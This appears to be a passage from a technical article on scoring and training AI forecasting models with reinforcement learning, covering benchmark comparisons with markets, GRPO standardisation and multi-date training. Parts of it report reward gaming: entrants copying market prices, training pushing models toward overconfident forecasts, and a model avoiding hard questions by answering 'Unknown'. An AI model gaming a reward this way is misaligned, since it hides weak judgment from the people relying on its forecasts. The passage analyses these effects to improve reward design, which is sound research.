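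### Borrowing the crowd's foresight

A forecaster can also do well early by copying people who have judged the question well. A bot that copies the crowd from Case 1 every day, giving 0.6 before the news and 0.95 after it, has a time-averaged Brier score of 0.113. It beats B's 0.175 without reading any news, and it gets credit for the crowd's early view and quick correction. Checking more often would make it follow the crowd more closely.

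If the site hides the crowd's forecast for the first seven days, the copier has to enter something like 0.5, and its score rises to 0.176, no better than B's. Metaculus likewise says that a simple bot that enters 50% during its hidden periods will score quite poorly. The copier can use the crowd's forecast once it appears, which is a reason to use a spot score taken at that moment.

In FutureEval, Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots throughout. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but not the bots'. This kept the two sides from copying each other directly, but the bots could still draw on human judgment, because some of the questions also appear on the main Metaculus site and a bot may find a betting market on the same event.

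ForecastBench openly gives entrants a market price. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-value for a difference was 0.41 for the best of these systems, which came from the company Cassi AI. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute cautions that its superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

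Each entrant makes only one forecast per market question, so frequent updating can't explain parity on those questions, though copying market prices might partly explain it. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, points out in its reply *Not So Fast* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. The company objects that nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently or merely aggregate prices "with extra steps". But a high correlation doesn't prove copying, because two good forecasters will agree on questions that are nearly settled, and about half of the benchmark's market questions have prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1.

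In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) calculates how an entrant would score on ForecastBench by submitting the price it was shown. The benchmark's index gives 100 to a perfect forecaster and 50 to one who always answers 50%. In August 2026, copying the price would have scored 70.9, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than that. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to submit the price unchanged.

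Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so neither result comes from copying the displayed price alone. The superforecasters had also seen a price, but it was ten days old by the time forecasts were due, and the market's Brier score had since improved from 0.084 to 0.077 (in the single form). An entrant could therefore beat the displayed price with no insight of its own by looking up the current one.

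A fairer test uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Dominus finds that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's, and each did significantly better than the market without the correction. Dominus justifies testing these two separately on the grounds that other people had singled them out beforehand. That justification is weak for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for being at the top of the table.

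### Same-moment prices and enough questions

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, build the comparison with the market into the score. Agents first submit their forecasts in encrypted form and reveal them only after the deadline, so nobody can copy a competitor. The organisers record the market price at that same deadline and calculate

Alpha score = market's Brier score − agent's Brier score

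If the market price is 0.6, the agent forecasts 0.8 and the answer is Yes, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. An agent that repeats the price scores zero. Agents may start from the price, but only their improvement on it counts. As in any comparison of forecasts made at the same moment, an agent can still gain by seeing news before the traders do, so the organisers would need to report its advantage at several lead times to separate foresight from speed.

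Small advantages take many questions to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an agent whose Brier score is truly 0.02 better than the market's needs about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of showing it. An advantage of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many.

FutureEval has only about 100 questions per season that the Pros also answer. Judging by the spread of the scores, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between bots and Pros only if the gap was at least about 5 points in spring or 9 in summer. Differences are harder to detect when the questions are split by lead time. If Metaculus divided the 99 spring questions into thirds, the bots' results on the longest and shortest lead times would have to differ by about 9 points to be distinguishable from chance. Metaculus would probably have to pool several seasons to learn whether the bots keep up with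 the Pros when the outcome is still months away.

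## How does a reward for early accuracy act on a model in training?

Developers can also use a score to train a forecaster. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. The method suits forecasting because forecasts can be scored once their questions resolve. The model must not already know the answers, so *AlphaBet* trains GLM-4.5-Air, a language model released in July 2025, only on forecasts dated August 2025 or later.

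### From a resolved question to a changed model

Recent forecasting experiments mostly use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) or a close variant. For each question, the training program does the following:

1. It gives the model the question and the evidence available on a certain date.
2. It has the model write several independent answers, each ending in a probability.
3. It scores each probability against the outcome.
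4. It subtracts the group's mean score from each score. It then makes the text behind above-average forecasts more likely and the text behind below-average ones less likely.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) samples four forecasts per event and uses the log score, while *AlphaBet* samples 16 and uses the Brier score. The table shows step 4 for a group of four forecasts, using the Brier score with its sign reversed so that higher is better. A positive number means that training makes the model more likely to give that forecast.

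| Forecast | If the answer is Yes | If the answer is No | Average if Yes has a 0.7 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 |
| 0.6 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 |
| 0.7 | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 |
| 0.8 | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 |

If the question resolves Yes, training strengthens 0.8 the most, although 0.7 was the correct forecast. The correct forecast scores highest only on average, so the model needs many questions to learn it. Subtracting the mean shrinks the average adjustment, by a quarter in a group of four, but doesn't change which forecast scores highest.

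The adjustment applies to everything the model wrote to reach its forecast. In *AlphaBet* that includes search queries and calculations, so the reward trains the model to find evidence as well as to judge it. Suppose the articles a model found support a probability of 0.7, but the full archive would support 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The missing evidence adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 adds another 0.01. The reward depends only on the total, so a better score doesn't show which ability improved.

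### Which dates earn the reward

The reward can cover only the last forecast, every dated forecast equally, or every forecast with extra weight on early dates. Suppose a model attempts the question in Case 1 twice, and the answer is Yes. In one attempt it forecasts 0.8 throughout, like Forecaster A. In the other it forecasts 0.5 until the news on day 8 and 0.99 afterwards, like Forecaster B. The program scores both attempts on days 1 and 9 and compares them separately on each date.

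| Reward | Effect on A and B, day 1 | Effect on A and B, day 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Last forecast only | none | −0.02 and +0.02 |
| Both dates equally | +0.105 and −0.105 | −0.02 and +0.02 |
| Day 1 counts three times | +0.315 and −0.315 | −0.02 and +0.02 |

An evaluator has to rank one forecaster above the other, but training can reinforce what each did well. If both dates count, it strengthens A's opening forecast and B's reaction to the news, which moves the model towards the ideal forecaster. This works because the program compares forecasts made on the same date. If it gave each attempt one averaged score instead, A's 0.04 would beat B's 0.125, and training would strengthen everything A did, including ignoring the news. Such mistakes cancel out over enough questions, but they slow learning.

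*AlphaBet* compares forecasts date by date and adds up the rewards with equal weights. Questions that stay open longer have more forecast dates, so they count more. The training questions have between three and ten dates, and one with ten counts more than three times as much as one with three.

A developer can also weight forecast dates by choosing how often to use them in training. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) picked one date per question at random between the question's opening and its scheduled close. Each question is used with only one date, but over many questions every part of the open period gets equal weight. Picking early dates more often would give early forecasts more weight.

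### What early weights change

Extra weight on early dates doesn't change the ideal forecast if the model handles each date independently. In the version of *AlphaBet* without a notebook, the model starts afresh on every date with a full research budget, so a forecast on day 1 can't affect a later one. The proof that fixed weights keep a time average proper therefore applies to training too. Tripling the weight of day 1 triples the penalty for an error on that day but doesn't change which forecast is best. If a date has zero weight, as early dates do when only the last forecast counts, the reward doesn't favour any forecast over another on that date.

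As in tournaments, the developer must fix the weights in advance, because weights that depend on the outcome reward exaggeration. Human forecasters may never notice this flaw, but training is likely to make a model exaggerate because it reinforces whatever scores well.

The proof describes the best possible forecasts, which a real model may never learn to make. Suppose a model notices reports that a deal is close but ignores how much time is left. Such reports support a probability of 0.6 a month ahead and 0.9 on the last day, and the model gives the same p in both cases. The p with the lowest expected penalty is a weighted average:

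p = (early weight × 0.6 + late weight × 0.9) / (early weight + late weight)

The model learns to forecast 0.9 if only the last forecast counts, 0.75 if both count equally, and 0.675 if the early one counts three times as much. In this example, extra early weight improves early forecasts but makes late ones worse. A model that also learned to use the date could give the right forecast both times, whatever the weights.

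Early forecasts also provide a noisier training signal, just as skill at early forecasting takes more questions to detect in a tournament. Tripling the weight on early forecasts triples the noise along with the signal, so it can't replace adding more questions.

### Notes and shared budgets

If the model carries information from one date to the next, the scoring weights can change its best strategy. In the second version of *AlphaBet*, the model keeps a notebook, as in *Forecast-Dojo*. A careful note on day 1 may improve that day's forecast only a little but improve the forecast on day 20 a lot.

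*AlphaBet* bases the reward for each date's output only on that date's forecast, so the model gets no credit for notes that prove useful later. The paper suggests this may be why the notebook didn't improve accuracy, and proposes that future work credit notes for later forecasts. A model trained that way would have to divide its effort between the current forecast and its notes, and extra weight on early dates would favour the forecast.

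A shared search budget creates a similar trade-off. *AlphaBet* avoids it by allowing up to 200 tool calls on every date. Suppose instead that a model has 12 searches to split between two dates, and that missing evidence raises each date's expected Brier score by 0.12 divided by the number of searches on that date. With equal weights, the best plan is six searches on each date, and missing evidence adds 0.02 to each score. If the first date counts four times as much, the best plan is eight searches on the first date and four on the second, and missing evidence adds 0.015 to the first score and 0.03 to the second. The model still does best by honestly reporting what its evidence supports, but the weights now affect how much evidence it has on each date.

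### Why rewarding small revisions teaches anchoring

In the Good Judgment Project's tournament, people who made small revisions tended to have good first forecasts. A developer might therefore be tempted to reward a model for revising less.

Suppose the training program adds a penalty of c times the squared revision to the Brier score. If the first forecast was p₁ and the evidence now supports q₂, the second forecast with the lowest expected penalty is

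p₂ = (q₂ + c × p₁) / (1 + c)

With c = 1, a model that first forecast 0.5 and then reads news supporting 0.9 gets its best expected score by reporting only 0.7, so the penalty trains it to anchor on its earlier forecast.

The penalty does give the model some extra incentive to make an accurate first forecast, because revising a bad one is penalized. If the model takes that later penalty into account, setting c = 1 makes an error in the first forecast count 1.5 times as much. But the developer could get the same benefit without distorting the second forecast by giving the first date a weight of 1.5.

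Rewarding agreement between early and late forecasts can make the late forecasts worse instead of improving the early ones. If the early forecast is 0.5 and the late one is 0.9, training can bring them closer by raising the first or lowering the second. A model that forecasts 0.5 on every date would get the full reward for agreement.

### Learning early forecasts from later ones

Later forecasts can still be useful for training if the program adjusts only the earlier ones. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) analyses a family of methods that do this. In one example, a forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday, giving a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional method compares both forecasts with the weather once Saturday arrives. *Temporal-difference learning* raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's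 forecast is available.

In the simplest version, with a separate stored forecast for each situation, the rule is

New early forecast = old early forecast + α × (next forecast − old early forecast)

With a learning rate α of 0.1, the forecast for days like Monday rises from 0.50 to 0.525. Tuesday's forecast doesn't change until Wednesday's arrives. The final forecast moves towards the actual weather, so the model can't satisfy the rule just by making its forecasts consistent with each other.

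Sutton uses a board game to show why learning from a later forecast can work better than learning from the outcome. A player reaches an unfamiliar position, which leads to one known to lose 90% of the time, but then wins by luck. Learning from the outcome alone would mark the unfamiliar position as winning. Temporal-difference learning marks it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses.

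Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of 0.6 today and, after tomorrow's news, will support either 0.7 or 0.5 with equal probability. Tomorrow's correct forecast and the eventual outcome both average 0.6, so either could be used as the training target for today's forecast. But the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.49, compared with 0.1 for tomorrow's forecast. If tomorrow's forecast is correct, training on it therefore takes about a twenty-fourth as many examples to reach the same precision.

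Sutton tested the idea on a random walk along a row of five positions. Each walk started in the middle and moved left or right with equal probability until it left the row at one end. The program had to learn the chance of leaving on the right from each position, which can be calculated exactly. It had 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the program went through each set repeatedly, learning only from the next forecast gave the lowest error, and learning only from outcomes gave the highest. Learning from outcomes minimized error on the ten walks in the training set, but not on new walks.

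When the program trained on each set only once, a mixture worked better. In this version, a revision also changes forecasts made k steps earlier, by a fraction λᵏ of the full adjustment. Only the latest forecast changes when λ = 0, while λ = 1 gives the same result as Sutton's conventional method of comparing every forecast with the outcome, because the successive revisions add up to the gap between the first forecast and the outcome. The best value in this test was about 0.3, partly because with λ = 0 the outcome takes many repetitions to affect the earliest forecasts.

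Training early forecasts toward later ones also passes on the later forecasts' mistakes. If a model moves only to 0.7 after news that supports 0.99, the method trains its earlier forecasts toward 0.7. Sutton gives a related example in which a normally bad position always leads to a win when an unfamiliar position comes before it. The method would wrongly mark the unfamiliar position as bad. *AlphaBet* and *Future-as-Label* avoid both problems by scoring every forecast against the outcome, but this gives a noisier training signal.

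### When the training formula distorts a proper reward

Standard GRPO has another step that can make a model overconfident even if the reward is strictly proper. After subtracting the group's mean score, it divides by the group's standard deviation. This *standardisation* gives every group adjustments of a similar size. In forecasting, however, the spread of the scores depends on the outcome.

In the group of four forecasts from 0.5 to 0.8, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.079 if the answer is Yes and 0.146 if it is No. Dividing by these standard deviations shrinks the penalties after a No relative to the rewards after a Yes. The true chance of Yes is 0.7, but the forecast of 0.8 now gets an average boost of 0.42, compared with 0.29 for the correct forecast.

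For large groups, *AlphaBet* derives the forecast that standardisation favours. On a yes/no question, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

Tilted target = (q / s₁) / [q / s₁ + (1 − q) / s₀]

Here q is the true probability, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the group's scores after a Yes and after a No. If q is 0.7, s₁ is 0.1 and s₀ is 0.3, the target is 7/(7 + 1) = 0.875 instead of 0.70. If s₁ and s₀ were equal, the target would equal q.

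The error then grows as training continues. When a group's forecasts lie close together around some value m, the two spreads have the ratio 1 − m to m under both the Brier and the log score. A model that correctly forecasts 0.7 therefore gets a target of 0.84. Once it forecasts 0.84, the target rises to 0.93, and after that to 0.97.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this drift in an experiment with known probabilities. They generated 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of Yes, and rewarded a very simple model with the log score. With standardisation, the model ended up giving the lowest available probability, 0.01, whenever the true rate was below one half, and the highest, 0.99, whenever it was above. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.239 with standardisation and 0.002 without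 it.

The same problem appeared in a language model that predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The gap was 0.292 with standardisation and 0.036 without. In both experiments, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50% hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the problem.

Turtel and colleagues saw similar behaviour on questions from Polymarket. After training with standardisation, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the 0–10% or 90–100% range, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without standardisation, only 7.9% were in those ranges. But the model trained without it sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese mid-answer, so the researchers added penalties for such text when they trained on a larger set of questions.

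*AlphaBet* tested the effect by training an agent that does its own research, with and without standardisation, under both the Brier and the log score. The Brier scores below use the doubled form, in which the untrained model scored 0.731.

| Training reward | With standardisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Training with standardisation left the model worse than it was at the start. Part of the gap in the first row comes from unusable answers. Out of 3,188, there were 121 with standardisation and 3 without. In the second row both versions had about ten unusable answers, so the gap must come from the probabilities. Among usable answers, the two versions ranked the correct answer first about equally often, but the standardised models were too confident. *AlphaBet* shows that standardisation can also flatten a forecast or shift probability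 between answers on questions with more than two answers, but in these runs it mainly made forecasts too extreme.

This matters for early judgment because early evidence is usually less decisive. If the correct forecast is 0.7, giving 0.99 instead adds 0.084 to the expected Brier score, but if it is 0.97, the same answer adds only 0.0004. Standardisation also cancels any extra weight on early dates, because tripling the weight on day 1 scores also triples the standard deviation they are divided by. A developer who wants early accuracy to count for more must leave out that division.

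Other common settings can also interfere. Some versions of GRPO penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour, so it has to balance forecast quality against staying close to that behaviour. Programs that use the log score usually put a floor under the probability to avoid infinite penalties. With the floor of 0.001 in *AlphaBet*, a model scores best by reporting an outcome with a true chance of 0.0005 as impossible. The floor's effect is small and doesn't arise with the Brier score.

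### Five proper rewards and one base model

Even without these distortions, rewards with the same ideal forecast can produce different forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model, GPT-OSS-120B, with five strictly proper scores. They wrote 8,041 yes/no questions from news events, 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. They trained each version for 200 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight forecasts per question. From each forecast's reward they subtracted the mean reward for that question, but they did not divide by the standard deviation.

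They used the log, Brier and spherical scores, along with two scores from the beta family, which lets a designer choose the probabilities at which errors matter most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises probabilities near 0.5.

The researchers then estimated where each version's improvement came from. *Bias* is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall, *information* is how well the forecasts track what will happen, and *noise* is variation unrelated to the outcome. The last three columns show each part's contribution to the improvement as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. Negative numbers mean the part got worse.

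| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |
| Untrained | 0.186 | 0.110 | – | – | – |

The versions trained on the log and Brier scores were almost equally accurate, but for different reasons. Log training reduced noise more, while Brier training did more to help the model tell likely events from unlikely ones. Averaging several forecasts removes much of the noise, so a user who can do that may prefer the Brier-trained model, while someone who acts on a single forecast may prefer the log-trained model because it is steadier.

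Such differences arise partly because the same improvement in a forecast changes the log and Brier scores by different amounts. If the answer is Yes, raising a forecast from 0.05 to 0.10 improves the log score about seven times as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.55, but improves the Brier score only about twice as much. Training on the log score therefore concentrates on confident mistakes, so a model stopped after 200 steps has been trained more on correcting them than one trained on the Brier score.

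Each row in the table comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier versions three times each. In those runs, the small gap in accuracy reversed, with mean Brier scores of 0.1651 for log training and 0.1662 for Brier training, but the difference in information and noise remained. The versions also used different amounts of computing. The one trained on Beta(8,8) wrote about seven times as much text per answer as the one trained on the spherical score.

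The experiment varied the scoring rule but not the timing of the forecasts or the weight on early dates. Changing the date weights might have a similar effect because, like changing the scoring rule, it alters which errors most affect training but not the ideal forecast. But these results can't show whether more weight on early dates would improve early judgment, or how much it would reduce late accuracy.

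## Does training on forecasts from several dates improve early judgment?

*AlphaBet* provides the most direct evidence. It trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 resolved Polymarket events with several forecast dates each, giving 3,965 event-date pairs. It trained a second copy on the same events with only one date each. Both copies then forecast 230 later events, from March to May 2026, at 797 event-date pairs.

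### Several dates against one

The researchers chose the single dates by splitting the events at random into three equal groups and taking a date from the early, middle or late part of each event's schedule, depending on its group. The single-date model's training therefore covered every stage of the open period, but only one stage of each event. Both models started from the same checkpoint and made the same number of forecasts in each training step.

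The table gives the share of correct top answers on the 230 events, and Brier scores in the doubled form. The researchers used 343 questions from FutureX, a second benchmark.

| Version of GLM-4.5-Air | Correct top answers | Brier, 230 events | Brier, FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Single-date training | 47.2% | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Multi-date training | 50.5% | 0.626 | 0.528 |
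| Multi-date training with notebook | 49.3% | 0.630 | 0.545 |

Training on one date per event accounted for about 60% of the total improvement on the 230 events, and adding more dates accounted for the rest. The additional dates helped more at longer lead times.

| Lead time | Multi-date model's lead over single-date model |
|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
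| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |

Multi-date training improved early forecasts more than four times as much as it improved the latest ones. FutureX can't confirm this pattern because it has no forecasts made more than a week ahead. The researchers made each one on the last Wednesday before the question's end date. The multi-date model's advantage on FutureX was only 0.012, about what the bottom row of the table would suggest.

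The multi-date model was still a much weaker forecaster than the market. It typically gave the actual outcome about two-thirds as much probability as the market did on the same date, while the untrained model gave it about half as much.

### Other explanations for the early gain

The multi-date model trained on almost four times as many distinct situations. Because both models trained for the same number of steps, the single-date model had to repeat each of its situations almost four times as often. Repetition can cause severe overfitting. In their 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once because, with repeated passes, it in effect learned the outcomes. *AlphaBet* chose its final checkpoints using separate events, which limits the harm from overfitting but doesn't make the comparison equal.

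A fairer comparison would be with a model trained on 3,965 different events, with one forecast date each. That model might well do better, because forecasts of the same event share one outcome, so adding dates gives a model fewer outcomes to learn from than adding events. Multi-date training would still be useful, because only a limited number of events resolve after a model's training data end.

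The two models also trained on different mixes of lead times. Under *Forecast-Dojo*'s rule, an event with 9 eligible days gets three forecast dates and an event with 100 gets ten. In a training set with equal numbers of both, the long events would supply half of the single-date examples but 77% of the multi-date ones. A larger share of the multi-date model's training examples therefore had long lead times, where it later showed its largest gains. If this explains the gains, then training on early forecasts works, but including several dates from the same event may not matter.

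Early forecasts also have more room for improvement, but raw scores differ too little to explain the pattern. In *Forecast-Dojo*, the models' average score was only about 10% worse on the first third of dates than on the last third. If training had cut every score by the same percentage, the early gain would have been only about 10% larger than the late one.

Overconfidence is a better candidate. Suppose a model always assigns a probability of 0.95 to its preferred answer on a yes/no question, when the evidence supports 0.65 early and 0.90 late. In the single form, the model's own error adds 0.09 to the early score and 0.0025 to the late one. If training just teaches the model to give 0.85, the early error falls to 0.04 and the late error stays at 0.0025. Only the early score improves, even though the model doesn't understand any event better than before.

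Less overconfidence improves early judgment, but making the untrained model's forecasts less extreme would achieve this with less work. It can't be the whole explanation here, because the share of correct top answers also rose, from 47.2% to 50.5%. *AlphaBet* reports that figure for all dates together, so the model may have become better at picking answers mainly on dates close to resolution. Publishing accuracy and calibration for each lead time would show whether it did.

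The published confidence intervals account for variation between test questions but not between training runs. Repeating both kinds of training would show how much of the 0.042 gap was due to chance.

### Finding evidence and reading it

A poor early forecast may come from missing the relevant articles or from misjudging what they imply. Let q be the probability of Yes that the whole archive supports on a certain date, h the probability supported by the articles the model found, and p the model's forecast. If nothing has leaked, the expected Brier score is the average of

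q(1 − q) + (q − h)² + (h − p)²

The first term is the uncertainty that nobody could remove on that date. *AlphaBet* calls the second the *information gap* and the third the *reporting gap*. Neither q nor h is observable, so the researchers estimated how training affected each gap by swapping evidence between models.

For every event and date, the researchers saved the search results and articles from four research sessions by the untrained model and four by the multi-date model. They left out the models' queries, reasoning and forecasts. Four models then forecast from the saved material without tools, and also from the question alone.

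| Model reading the evidence | Evidence found by untrained model | Evidence found by multi-date model | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, multi-date | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

All four models did better with the evidence the trained model found, by 0.011 to 0.016. Because GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also improved, the articles must have been more useful in general, not just better suited to the model that found them. When the trained and untrained GLM used the same evidence, the trained one did better by about 0.06. Better reading of the evidence therefore accounts for roughly four fifths of the improvement from 0.702 to 0.628.

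That improvement of 0.074 is smaller than the 0.105 in the main test. The untrained model scored 0.731 when it did its own research, but 0.702 when it only had to read the findings of such research. Part of the difference may come from how unusable answers were scored. The main test gave them the worst possible score, while the swap test treated them as forecasts that gave every answer equal probability. Some of the 0.105 improvement may therefore come from the trained model producing usable answers more often.

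The question-only column is the most relevant to early judgment, because a forecaster often has little evidence when a question opens. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771. The untrained model did worse, so it was overconfident. The trained model scored 0.765, barely better than equal probabilities. Training seems to have removed the overconfidence without adding much insight into events the model had read nothing about. GPT-5.6 Terra's 0.725 suggests that a better score was possible, although that model's knowledge runs to mid-February 2026, two weeks before the test period.

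The swaps compare the multi-date model with the untrained one, not with the single-date model, and *AlphaBet* pools the results across all lead times. They therefore can't show whether the gain of 0.072 beyond 14 days came from better searching or better reading. The researchers could find out by repeating the swaps between the single-date and multi-date models at each lead time.

### Notes on one event, lessons from many

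The version with a notebook did slightly worse than the version that started afresh on every date. *AlphaBet* plausibly attributes this to notes earning no credit for helping later forecasts. The reward trains the model to use existing notes, since they affect that day's forecast, but hardly trains it to write good ones.

The FutureX scores suggest that this explanation may be incomplete. No model carried notes in that test, but the one trained with a notebook still scored 0.017 worse than the other. If that gap isn't due to chance, training with notes produced a slightly weaker forecaster even when it had no notes to read. Models may also read accumulated material badly. Yuan and colleagues found that their small models often did worse when given all the news since a question opened, and suggest that the models treated old and new items as equally important.

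*ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash general lessons from events that had already resolved. Each week, the model compared its original reasoning on resolved questions with a second analysis written in hindsight, then revised its lessons for each type of question. For questions about app rankings, a useful lesson is to look at recent changes in rank rather than rely on a famous brand. On two benchmarks, both models had better average Brier scores and calibration with these lessons than with any of the other memory systems tested.

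Forecasters can learn which parts of their reasoning were right only after an event resolves. Lessons from earlier events are available on the first day of a new question, when a notebook about that question is still empty. Testing ForecastCompass on first forecasts alone would show whether these lessons help most at that stage.

### Training with one date per event

Other researchers have trained forecasters with one date per event, and their main results combine all lead times. Turtel and colleagues chose each date at random and supplied news headlines from before it. On 1,265 later questions, single forecasts from the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.215. An average of seven forecasts from their best trained model scored 0.190, and the market price at the same moments scored 0.151.

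*Future-as-Label* reports a larger improvement. Its researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with lead times from days to several weeks. On 293 questions from Metaculus, the Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179, and the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.218 to 0.104. The untrained model had scored barely better than answering 50% to every question, so correcting its poor calibration could explain much of the gain. Both teams know the date of every forecast, so they could calculate results by lead time without training anything new.

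Like the swap tests, a third study suggests that training helps more when the model has evidence to read. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes work from March 2026 by Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on roughly 10,000 questions about whether something would happen by a certain date. The model's average Baseline score on unseen Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. The gain was 7 points when the model had both research and forecasting tools, but only 3 when it had neither. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the research from that of the tools.

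Mantic's tools have the model describe when an event might happen, using several weighted scenarios, rather than give a single probability. A program then calculates the chance that the event happens before the deadline. The same answer implies how the forecast should fall on each later day if nothing happens. An evaluator could therefore score one early judgment over the whole period the question is open without penalising the model for failing to revise it.

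### A month without news

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) come closest to training only early judgment. They generated about 52,000 questions from news reports and gave their model, OpenForecaster, only articles published at least a month before each question's resolution date. They did this to prevent leaks, but it also meant the model could never earn a reward by reacting to late news. On 302 held-out questions, the 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times as large.

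The evidence in this test is a month old, but the questions may contain newer information. One question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025, and adds that parliament is scheduled to vote. A forecaster with only June's news learns from the question that a vote is coming. OpenForecaster's good results therefore show skill at answering well-chosen questions from old evidence, which is easier than foreseeing that those questions will arise.

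Chandak and colleagues also tested forecasts on questions about events up to 2028 by checking whether the model's answers to related questions were consistent. Training improved two measures of consistency by 44% and 19%. This is encouraging because contradictory forecasts can't all be right, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, and the outcomes aren't known yet.

*AlphaBet* retrained GLM-4.5-Air by the same method on 52,183 newly generated questions. On the paper's 230 events, the retrained model scored 0.765, worse than the untrained model's 0.731, although it improved on FutureX from 0.612 to 0.583. Training also reduced its tool calls per forecast from 12.4 to 8.3. The paper suggests that a model trained on evidence someone else has collected doesn't learn to look for its own.

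This result weakens the idea that a larger number of distinct situations is enough to explain *AlphaBet*'s success. But the comparison is imperfect because OpenForecaster gives a probability for only one answer. The researchers had to divide the remaining probability equally among the other options, which can produce a poor Brier score even when the main answer is sensible.

### Early questions and the temptation not to answer

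Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding a model with a Brier score can lead it to avoid answering hard questions. When an agent names a single answer, their score for open-ended questions works like *FutureSim*'s. If the answer has probability a of being right and the model reports that probability, its expected score is a², which is 0.36 when a is 0.6 but only 0.01 when a is 0.1. On a hard question, the model gains almost nothing by proposing an answer instead of writing "Unknown" with a probability of zero. After training on this reward alone, it wrote "Unknown" with a probability of zero on about 40% of the questions.

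Adding one point for every correct answer reduced that share to about 4%. The expected reward becomes a + a², which is 0.11 for the hard question. The model still can't raise its expected reward by misstating its probability, because the extra point depends only on the answer it names. Accuracy improved, and the Brier score on the validation questions was as good as before.

This matters for early forecasts because the right answer is often hard to identify a month ahead and obvious on the last day. Tripling the early Brier rewards would raise the value of a one-in-ten guess from 0.01 to 0.03, still far less than the added point provides. For open-ended questions, rewarding correct guesses may therefore improve early judgment more than giving early dates extra weight.

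### Rewarding the reasoning before the outcome

Training on outcomes delays the reward longest for early forecasts, and it can reward bad reasoning. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* avoids both problems by training without outcomes. The researchers had examined 150 research sessions on 30 live questions and found that sessions with reasoning errors predicted the outcome correctly about as often as sessions without them.

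The DeepForecaster agent pauses during its research to write a *belief state*, which contains its current probabilities, the evidence so far, a record of its searches and a list of things still to check. It then discards the raw search results and continues from this summary. Another language model grades each stretch of research from 0 to 1 on the searches, the treatment of evidence, the reasoning, the probabilities and the accuracy of the summary. A serious fault, such as an invented fact, earns −1. A justified decision to leave the forecast unchanged can get full marks, and so can a large revision that the evidence supports. This avoids teaching the agent to anchor on its earlier forecasts, as a penalty on revisions would.

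The table shows results in the single form on 126 Polymarket questions and 229 from ForecastBench. PPO is an alternative to GRPO.

| Version of Qwen3.6 | Polymarket | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.221 | 0.198 |
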